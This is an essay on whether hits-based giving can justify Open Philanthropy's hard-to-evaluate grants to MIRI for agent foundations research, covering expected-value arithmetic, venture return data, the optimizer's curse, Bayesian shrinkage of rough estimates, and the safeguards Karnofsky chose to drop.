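# Hits-based giving as a reason to fund alignment theory that cannot be evaluated

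## What hits-based giving is and what research it was asked to support

Hits-based giving is a policy of funding charitable projects that will mostly fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes, or hits, will outweigh the failures. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the policy in an April 2016 essay. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to the institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. When it made the first of these grants in 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate". Whether hits-based giving can justify funding such work depends on the details of the policy and on exactly what Open Philanthropy was unable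 to judge.

The policy rests on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy under the funder's new name, illustrates this with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would prevent 5,000 if it succeeded, but it has only a 10% chance of success and otherwise achieves nothing. On average each grant prevents 500 deaths, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

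Risk alone is therefore no reason to fund a project. The preference for risky grants rests on a further empirical claim, that the best opportunities in philanthropy tend to be long shots. In one standard example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid agricultural scientists in the 1940s to breed better crops for poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved about a billion people from starvation. In another, Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill in the 1950s. One such success could make up for many failures. But people remember these cases because they succeeded, and the examples don't show how many comparable bets failed.

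In 2016, Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, even without strong evidence or expert agreement. Coefficient Giving's forecast is now milder. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

### Open Philanthropy and GiveWell

Karnofsky first became known for the opposite approach. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld left the hedge fund where they worked and founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that help the most people for the least money and publishes its reasoning in detail. GiveWell (2021) requires its Top Charities to have a high likelihood of substantial direct impact, as distinct from a lower likelihood of enormous impact. In March 2024, for example, it granted $9 million to Malaria Consortium to give about 1.5 million children preventive malaria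 medicine, at around $6 a child. GiveWell estimated that the grant would save about 2,500 lives, or one life for every $3,600. An outsider who doubts that estimate can check how many children received the medicine, what it cost, and how much it lowers mortality.

GiveWell now directs most of its funds to programmes outside its Top Charities. In 2025, these programmes received $303 million, 71% of the total (GiveWell, 2026). Hits-based giving therefore contrasts more sharply with the Top Charities than with GiveWell as a whole.

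Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The couple wanted to give away most of their fortune and had found little guidance on how to do it well. The partnership was first called GiveWell Labs. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

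In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had "in some ways" opposite philosophies. GiveWell looked for proven programmes whose whole case it could explain online, while Open Philanthropy looked for bold projects with long time horizons, including ones whose merits an outsider would need much discussion, expertise and trust to see. For MIRI, the difficulty outsiders have in seeing a project's merits matters most. A reader who finds a GiveWell recommendation unconvincing has found a fault in it, at least by GiveWell's own standard, but a reader who finds a hits-based grant unconvincing may only lack the background to judge it.

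### MIRI and agent foundations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, for several years it mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. It focused on what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention.

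The institute turned to mathematics around 2013. In November 2012 Yudkowsky and three others spent a week on what MIRI (2013) later counted as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The next month Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January, and the organisation made technical research its main activity. It remained small, spending $1.65 million in 2015 and taking in slightly less.

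MIRI's research programme, which it named agent foundations, aims to produce a formal theory of how an ideal agent reasons and decides. It is based on the view that people should be able to say what good reasoning is before they try to build a trustworthy reasoner. Open Philanthropy reviewed the part of the programme called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which covers logical uncertainty, decision theory and how an agent should reason about agents similar to itself.

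The decimal digit of π in position 10^100 is an example of logical uncertainty. No computer can reach that digit, but a long enough calculation would prove which of the ten possible values is correct and refute the other nine. The standard rules of probability give every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0, so they require probability 1 for the correct value and 0 for the rest. Nobody knows which value is correct, so a sensible person who has to bet gives each one a probability of 1/10, which breaks the rules.

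The ten probabilities should still add up to 1, and the statement that the digit is even should still get 5 × 1/10 = 1/2. But a reasoner can only enforce the relations it has noticed between statements, and noticing all of them would require the proofs it lacks the resources to do. The digits of π are also an easy case, because they look random and 1/10 is an obvious starting point. If a conjecture has held in the first billion cases checked, the standard rules don't determine how probable it is, or how much more probable it should become after holding in the next billion. Like the statements about the digit, the conjecture may already be provable or refutable.

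Open Philanthropy described the task as assigning "reasonable" probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify. The quotation marks are Open Philanthropy's. The difficulty is defining "reasonable", which someone has to do before anyone can prove that a method gives reasonable probabilities. MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion, meaning research that makes a confused question clear enough to state and work on. Successful deconfusion may produce no more than a good definition.

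This research is relevant to AI because an agent that chooses between actions has to predict their consequences, and some of those consequences depend on computations that it cannot finish in time. For example, they may depend on what another program does. If that program resembles the agent, the agent has to reason about reasoning much like its own, and if the two are near copies facing the same choice, it is unclear whether the agent should treat the other's decision as independent of its own. A better theory of these matters might help engineers build systems whose behaviour they can predict, but nobody has yet taken the many steps from a definition of reasonable probability to a safer machine.

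### Four ways in which such work is unevaluable

Work is unevaluable, as the term is used here, when a funder cannot judge its value when deciding whether to fund it. MIRI's work was unevaluable for several reasons, and waiting removes only some of them.

MIRI stood outside mainstream academia, and its work did not always belong to any academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy could find relatively few people who clearly had the right background to assess it. The circle was small enough for roles to overlap. Paul Christiano, one of the four participants in the 2012 workshop, was by 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and it asked for newer papers partly because he might have collaborated on the older ones. The shortage of judges can ease as a field grows and more people learn enough to assess its results, and Open Philanthropy expected interest in the area to grow. But people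 who learn a subject from its founders may become competent to judge the work without being independent of them.

**Agent foundations gives no interim measurements of progress.** Much philanthropy with distant goals can be measured along the way. Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning aims to lower the amount of lead in people's blood, which can take years, so the funder also tracks lead in spices and paint. This is a good substitute because the link to blood lead is secure. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Agent foundations also has intermediate products, namely definitions, theorems and papers. But whether a theorem about logical uncertainty lowers the risk from advanced AI is the point in dispute, so counting theorems doesn't measure progress against that risk. Another ten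 years of work could produce many more theorems and leave the link as uncertain as before. A funder would need an agreed test of whether the theory helps with anything outside itself.

**Its payoff depends on what future AI systems are like.** Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed in 2016 that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. A theory of ideal agents might matter a great deal for a machine that engineers design from explicit principles, but very little for one that emerges from training. People can eventually examine the systems that get built to see which kind they are, but a funder who pays for safety research early will have spent the money by then, and one who waits may fund it too late.

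**Some of the research is withheld from publication.** One of the five results MIRI submitted for review in 2016, on a method named logical induction, had no written paper. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the funder was commissioning outside reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. MIRI was discussing the result publicly by the time Open Philanthropy explained its grant, but a grantee decides when to end secrecy and may never do so. Secrecy also worsens the shortage of judges, because it keeps the work from some of the few people able to assess it.

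### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky had doubted the institute for years. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he said he did not think it was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell would not recommend it. He had three main objections to its ideas. First, an AI built to maximise a supposedly "Friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous, because its builders would be staking everything on an untested theory. Second, the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool such as Google Maps, which works out the best route and leaves the driving to the user. Third, its picture of the future was so specific that he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.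 He also criticised the organisation for weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of its own progress. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky also said that more impressive achievements or endorsements might change his mind, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. Four years later he had changed his mind, but mostly for other reasons. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his shift from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He had once guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons to be unconcerned. After getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no established field had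 the relevant expertise. The history of philanthropy had also persuaded him that people sometimes achieve a great deal by reasoning alone, without the cycle of trial and correction he had thought essential. None of the reasons in his summary concerned the quality of MIRI's results.

Supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute's goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the probability of success was tiny. He rejected this argument as invalid in his 2012 critique, and he did not retract that objection in his 2016 summary. A case for MIRI that is consistent with both hits-based giving and his objection therefore needs a probability of success that is low but not tiny, and someone has to estimate it.

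## The arithmetic of rare successes, and what happens when the probability is a guess

Karnofsky's example of two $1 million grants shows how much depends on that estimate. The safe grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The risky grant prevents 5,000 deaths if it succeeds, so if its probability of success is p, it prevents 5,000p deaths in expectation. The two grants break even when p is 10%. In general, the break-even probability is the value of the safe grant divided by the value of the hit.

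If the risky grant has a 20% chance of success, it is worth twice as much as the safe one. At 1%, it prevents only 50 deaths in expectation, 450 fewer than the safe grant. The researchers, their plan and the number of deaths a success would prevent can be the same in both cases. To break even at 1%, a success would have to prevent 50,000 deaths.

The example also assumes that a failed grant loses only the money. Coefficient Giving now warns that failed high-risk bets can do real harm, as when an advocacy campaign sets back its own cause. If failure did as much harm as 100 deaths, the two grants would have equal expected value when 5,000p − 100(1 − p) = 500, and the break-even probability would rise to 11.8%.

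A funder can use a probability even if it is a guess. Suppose the funder can't tell whether p is 1% or 19% and considers the two equally likely. The risky grant then prevents either 50 or 950 deaths in expectation, and the average is still 500. For a single decision only the average matters, so the funder doesn't need to know p precisely. But its guesses must not be too high on average, and over a series of grants it needs a way to check whether they are.

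### The evidence that a few successes dominate

Besides the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, Karnofsky's 2016 essay cited the conservative legal movement in the United States. Steven Teles, who wrote a book on the subject, argues that conservative donors spent heavily on long-term, high-risk goals whose success they could not predict, and that they profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky noted that he picked his cases for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy omits the legal movement and cites the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine when many scientists were sceptical.

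At the $3,600 per life that GiveWell estimated for its malaria grant, saving the billion lives attributed to the Green Revolution would cost $3.6 trillion. Even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only a thousandth of those lives, saving that many would cost $3.6 billion at the same rate.

But these are the cases people remember. To learn whether the policy works, one would have to compare the good the hits did with the cost of all the grants, including the forgotten ones. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered to pay someone to do this for the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

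Coefficient Giving has also named hits of its own. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It funded campaigns that won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. It names disappointments too. Its grants for gene drives against malaria have not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness spending its grantees called for never happened. The funder chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often its grants succeed.

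Venture capital has better records. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) covers every American startup in a commercial database that received its first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of the total gross return. Many startups had no recorded final value, so the economists estimated it and found that a wide range of assumptions gave similar results. They also cite William Sahlman's data on eleven early-stage venture firms, where 64% of investments ended at a loss and the best 8% produced about 60% of the gross return.

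*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports on a larger sample, more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 compiled by the firm Correlation Ventures. Almost two thirds failed to return the money invested, and only about 4% returned more than ten times that amount. Seth Levine, an investor, had shared the common belief that about a third of investments lose everything, a third roughly break even and a third do well. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports similar results from Correlation Ventures' later analysis of newer data.

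These figures support the claim that a few successes dominate, at least in venture capital, but they don't show that betting on rare successes is profitable. A lottery also gives most of its prize money to a few tickets, and the average buyer loses. A funder needs to know the average return with every loss included, which is hard to learn when returns are heavy-tailed. Imagine 100 equal investments, of which 99 return nothing and one returns 150 times its cost. The portfolio makes a 50% profit, but until the one success comes in, it appears to have lost everything.

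The size of the hits matters as well as their number. *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that among investments returning more than ten times their cost, the average return was almost 70 times for great funds and about 20 times for good funds. Part of this difference arises because the comparison sorts funds by performance, so a fund that happens to own one enormous success is counted as great.

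Experienced investors also seem to have trouble telling which of their own investments will be hits. Kerr and his co-authors obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave each startup when they first invested. These scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The partners had already rejected many other startups, so they may still have been good at avoiding bad ones. But Wildeford points out that if a funder selects poorly, hits-based giving becomes random giving and does about as well as the average project, which may be worse than a proven programme against global poverty.

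Venture investors make up for their poor foresight partly by paying for tests. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so an investor who has to pay for all of it at once should refuse. Suppose an early experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, that a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, and that a bad result rules success out. After a good result the project is worth $1,000 in expectation, or $890 more than it costs. A 10% chance of that gain makes the experiment worth paying for at any price below $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor can stop after a bad result. Agent foundations has no agreed test of this kind, so a funder has to either commit the full cost at the start or refuse.

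### How little a run of failures teaches

A funder without interim tests can still look at its record. Suppose it claims that each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, and all twenty of its independent grants fail. The probability of twenty failures is 0.9^20, or 12%, if the claim is true, and 0.99^20, or 82%, if each grant really had a 1% chance.

The ratio of these two figures, about 6.7, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the failures favour 1% over 10%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 87%. Twenty failures are therefore a real reason to doubt a claim of 10%, but they barely help distinguish 1% from 0.1%, where the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

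| True chance of a hit | Chance that 20 grants all fail | Chance that 100 grants all fail | Failures in a row needed to reject this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column uses the conventional 5% level, meaning that if the claimed rate were true, a run of failures this long would happen less than one time in twenty. At $1 million a grant, a funder would have to spend about $300 million without a hit to reject a claimed rate of 1%. A funder who is right about the 1% still has a 37% chance of seeing no hit in its first hundred grants, and would then look much like a funder whose real rate is 0.1%.

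A success is stronger evidence about a funder's hit rate than a failure is. It is ten times as probable at a hit rate of 10% as at 1%, so one success more than cancels the evidence from twenty failures. But the funder has to be able to recognise a success. If experts still disagree about a theorem's worth ten years after its proof, the funder can't record the grant as a success or a failure, and it learns nothing about its hit rate.

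These calculations also assume that the grants are independent, and grants that rest on the same premise are not. Suppose twenty research projects can succeed only if a certain theory is relevant to future technology, which is 20% likely, and that each project then has a 50% chance. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of hits is still two. But that is a weighted average of about ten hits if the theory is relevant and none if it isn't, so the probability that all twenty fail is 80%, compared with 12% for independent projects.

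The correlation between any two of these projects is 0.44. Twenty of them spread risk about as well as 2.1 independent bets, according to a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of projects. Funding more such projects would barely spread the risk further, because the equivalent number of independent bets cannot exceed 2.25. If the projects were certain to succeed whenever the premise held, all twenty would amount to a single bet.

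In this example, twenty failures would be strong evidence against the shared premise but weak evidence about the funder's judgement in general, since it has only been wrong about one thing. The same applies to repeated grants to a single organisation. The grants to MIRI, for example, all depended largely on whether a theory of ideal agents would help with real AI systems. Coefficient Giving's work on housing, farm animals and protein design spreads its risk much better, but success in those fields is weak evidence about whether agent foundations was a good bet.

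### Why the best-looking grant tends to disappoint

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average across all the projects it considers, it should expect the projects it chooses to fall short of their estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose three grants are equally good, and a funder estimates the value of each with a typical error, or standard deviation, of 1. If the funder picks the grant with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the most favorable error, and that estimate is on average 0.85 above the true value. With thirty such grants, the highest estimate averages about 2 above the true value, because each additional grant is another chance for a large error.

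Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the true values of the three grants are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the funder picks the best grant 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these disappointment figures as a correction, because the original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 due to an error in their simulation.

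The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the funder may still be choosing well, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate attached to the choice. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost of the job.

When some estimates are much rougher than others, though, the curse can also lead to worse choices. Suppose a well-understood grant is worth 2 and a speculative one is worth 0, and the funder's typical error is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The funder will prefer the speculative grant 42% of the time, and when it does, its estimate of that grant's value will average about 9. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this worry about comparisons between causes, since people are much less certain about the value of AI safety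 research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

Hits-based giving is especially exposed to this problem, because its funders look for projects that are hard to assess and that others have overlooked. Coefficient Giving now says it suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants in some cases, even when a riskier grant has a higher estimated expected value.

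### Shrinking a rough estimate

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before making it. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits. He was criticising donors who multiplied several guesses together and treated the result as the expected value, on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

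He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, this simplifies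 to:

adjusted estimate = original estimate / (1 + error variance)

Suppose someone estimates that a project is worth 100, or a hundred times the typical spread among projects. If the error variance is 10,000, so that the typical error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted estimate is 100 / 10,001, or about 0.01. If careful research reduces the error variance to 100, the adjusted estimate rises to 100 / 101, or about 0.99. That is about a hundred times higher, but still only about 1% of the original estimate. Under a normal prior with a variance of 1, a true value near 100 is so improbable that the adjustment removes almost all of the estimate as error.

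Karnofsky concluded that informal discounts are often far too small. A donor who cuts the estimate of 100 by 90% may feel cautious, but the resulting 10 is still a thousand times the adjusted figure in the rougher case.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but objected to the choice of prior. He wrote that the right distribution for cases like these is neither normal nor log-normal. Karnofsky replied that he found those distributions more reasonable for such cases than Ord seemed to, and that most of his argument didn't depend on them.

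The shape of the prior matters a great deal for hits-based giving, because the policy assumes that a few projects are vastly better than the rest, and a normal prior gives that almost no probability. A simple alternative draws 99% of projects from the same narrow distribution as before and 1% from one a hundred times as wide. The table applies Bayes' rule to an estimate of 100 under the normal prior, under this alternative, and under a version in which only 0.1% of projects come from the wide distribution.

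| Error variance | Normal prior | 1% from the wide spread | 0.1% from the wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 99 |

With the more precise estimate, a funder who accepts that one project in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, might be exceptional should believe nearly all of the claim, because a value near 100 is a much better explanation for the estimate than an error ten times the usual size. A funder with a normal prior would dismiss the same estimate. Belief in hits is thus partly self-protecting, since it gives a funder grounds to accept extreme estimates that a sceptic would discard. The two could settle their disagreement by counting hits among comparable projects, but nobody has that count for philanthropy.

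With the rough estimate, belief in hits makes much less difference. It raises the adjusted figure from 0.01 to 0.46, which is still less than half a percent of the claim, and that figure would fall almost tenfold if the funder thought hits were ten times rarer. The estimate adds very little to what the funder already believed about how common hits are. The same is likely to be true of research that a funder can't evaluate. To get from the first row to the second by collecting opinions, the funder would need a hundred independent estimates as good as the first, but there were few independent judges of MIRI's work.

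### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Karnofsky also applied his formula to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you give him $10. You are nearly certain that he is lying. But if the probability you assign to his threat stays fixed, however small it is, he can name enough victims to make the expected harm outweigh the $10. Karnofsky saw the same reasoning in arguments for funding work to prevent human extinction at "any imaginable probability of success".

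He answers that the typical error grows with the claim. If someone claims a value of X and the typical error is also X, the adjusted estimate is X / (X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger weakens his case by naming more victims.

This also depends on the prior. The mugger's larger claims count for less as long as the prior probability of a value above X falls faster than 1/X. If it falls more slowly, the prior has no finite mean, and larger claims count for more however rough they are. Someone who believes in hits-based giving therefore needs a prior with a tail heavy enough to take the Green Revolution seriously but light enough that the mugger's claims count for less as they grow.

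Philosophers have also considered cases where the probability is not in doubt. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson (2022) argues that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In one argument, he starts with a certain benefit and assumes that a slightly lower probability is always worth accepting for a sufficiently larger prize. If each step lowers the probability by 1%, it falls below one in a billion after about 2,060 steps. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the certain benefit.

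Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to hold either that at some step no increase in the prize would make up for a 1% lower probability, or that a series of improvements can end in something no better than the start. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call the problem a paradox and find every response hard to accept, including taking the gamble.

Some critics accept the drawbacks of resisting fanaticism. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and many risks below it can add up to a serious one. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2024), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, questions another of Wilkinson's arguments. Wilkinson claims that people who reject fanaticism can choose a safe option even though they know that learning more about distant history would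 make them prefer the risky one, whatever they learned. Russell replies that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism itself, although a restricted version still supports it.

A funder can accept a 10% chance of a hit without taking a side in this dispute. Any plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities is far below 10%, and people act on chances of that size when they choose a risky operation or apply for a competitive job. A claimed rate of 10% could also be rejected after 29 independent failures in a row, while rejecting a claimed rate of one in a billion would take about three billion. Without a detailed model or a very long record, nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, yet the expected value of the gamble differs a thousandfold between them.

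But the 10% has to be the chance that the grant brings about the whole benefit. In Karnofsky's example, the $1 million grant raises the probability of success from zero to 10%. A grant to an existing research programme might raise it from 9.9% to 10%, which adds only a tenth of a percentage point. The probability also shrinks when success takes several steps. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy later put about 10% credence in the approach behind HRAD, but a correct approach doesn't by itself prevent a disaster. If a theory has a 10% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being used by engineers if it is right, and a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe if it is used, the combined probability is one in a thousand.

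With enough at stake, much smaller probabilities can still pass the break-even test. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation, sixteen times what Karnofsky's safe grant achieves. Aviation engineers routinely work with probabilities smaller than one in a million, but they can test components and learn from millions of flights. A funder of alignment theory has no comparable record, so its estimate of a one-in-a-million effect could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the true effect were one in a hundred million, the grant would save 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the safe one.

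## Which safeguards hits-based giving drops and which it keeps

A funder whose probability estimates may be wrong by a factor of a hundred depends heavily on how it picks projects. Much of Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy is about how to pick them. He listed seven rules that he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for hits-based giving, then described the principles he meant to use instead.

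Karnofsky dropped any rule that would systematically discourage the best giving opportunities imaginable, such as the Green Revolution. This test doesn't account for the worthless projects a rule keeps out. A rule that excludes one great project and a thousand worthless ones fails the test, but whether a funder should drop it depends on how much the thousand would cost and whether anything else would keep them from being funded.

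### The seven rules

Karnofsky did not require strong evidence, because good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce. A funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for. Policy work and scientific research are also hard to test in advance, and he thought most past hits had lacked strong evidence that directly predicted their success. He did not require a high probability of success either, because a funder can rarely justify estimating one without such evidence.Such requirements do protect funders, since requiring evidence screens out programmes that sound sensible but fail when measured, and requiring good odds screens out grants whose supporters have exaggerated an unlikely payoff.

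He also did not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, though he wanted to know the views of both. Early work that eventually changes expert opinion on an important topic would be a strong candidate for a hit, and a funder that defers to experts could never pay for it. He thought a funder could often learn enough about the key issues to take a side when experts disagreed. Deference protects a funder from backing ideas that specialists have already tried or that have flaws only specialists would notice.

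Hits-based giving keeps one test involving experts. Karnofsky wrote that it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the funder, and he counted anyone with a great deal of experience of the issue as an expert. A bad idea can easily pass this test. If it appeals to one expert in twenty, a funder that consults twenty experts independently has a 64% chance of finding at least one supporter, and a funder that consults fifty has a 92% chance. In a small field, a project can even pass with support only from people close to it. This matters for MIRI because a single favourable reviewer carried weight when its support came up for renewal in 2017.

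He also set aside the rule of avoiding controversy. He expected many hits to come from changing social norms or the minds of powerful people, and neglected causes often have norms or organised groups against them. He thought governments and other funders had neglected research on the contraceptive pill because the pill was highly controversial. But he took two arguments for avoiding controversy seriously. People should be less confident when intelligent and well-meaning opponents disagree with them, and two camps that spend money against each other may achieve no more than if neither had spent any. Avoiding controversy keeps a funder from paying for one side of such a stalemate, or for the wrong side of a dispute it has misunderstood.

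Karnofsky did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing either. He worried that staff would anticipate the public write-up and avoid grants that were complicated to justify. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and other staff prepared a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. The public version was supposed to give the main arguments on both sides, the key premises, the process, and how a reader could reach a confident view.

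Five months later, Karnofsky (2016) went further, explaining in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of the case. Because the general public never saw the full argument, it offered few useful criticisms, and Open Philanthropy got most of its criticism from the communities that knew each subject best. Relying on them saves time, but in alignment theory the best-informed community included the grantee, whereas a written case can let a reader with no stake in the project notice a missing step.

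Karnofsky used his own situation to show what a funder could lose by avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. He shared a house with friends who were also interested in effective altruism. If friends had to recuse themselves, he would lose the advice of some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a few projects produce most of the good, excluding those people's ideas could greatly reduce the value of the whole portfolio.

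He admitted that such ties greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity. Staff were to disclose their ties to decision-makers, ask how those ties might distort their judgement, look for the best counter-arguments, learn the main issues for themselves where practical, and consult colleagues without such ties. Even then, he expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends strongly supported and that interested few people outside their circle. A strict rule against such ties would prevent a grant to a friend whose project would look ordinary if a stranger had proposed it.

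Outsiders lost one way of checking for this in August 2017. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most old disclosures from its website, partly to protect people's privacy. Investigators still had to disclose relationships internally. The current rules go beyond the essay's precautions. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators keep lists of relevant relatives, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update them at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw from the case.

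Finally, Karnofsky was prepared to look overconfident and underinformed. In his ideal case, a funder sees potential in an extremely important idea that most of the world overlooks, so most people who hear of the grant will think it a poor decision. He conceded that they might be right, even if the funder had tried hard to find other perspectives. Accepting this drops a safeguard, because a funder that cares how it looks will at least hesitate before spending millions on a hunch.

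These rules also back one another up. A funder that is too close to a grantee may still discover its mistake if it has to persuade sceptical experts or explain its reasoning to strangers in writing. But the hit Karnofsky imagined would break most of the seven rules at once, so a funder willing to make such grants also gives up most of the checks that could catch its mistakes.

### What is left to choose with

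Karnofsky then asked whether a funder without evidence, consensus or conventional wisdom has any principled way to tell good giving from bad. He said he didn't know enough about the philanthropists behind past hits to answer with much confidence, but he offered a set of working principles.

The funder should assess a problem's importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little attention others give it) and tractability (whether more funding could bring progress). Importance and neglectedness are often fairly easy to judge, but they are little help in evaluating any one project. A donor in 2016 could agree that advanced AI mattered enormously and that few people worked on its risks, and still have no idea whether agent foundations would help. That was a question about tractability, which was what Open Philanthropy had the most trouble judging in MIRI's case.

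A funder that can't assign probabilities to every outcome should consider the best and worst plausible cases. Karnofsky used the best case as a stand-in for importance, and the worst case to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counter-arguments. Neither case includes the probability of success, which decided the comparison between his two $1 million grants. Any theory meant to prevent human extinction has an enormous best case, however weak the theory is, so the best case can't help a funder choose between two such theories.

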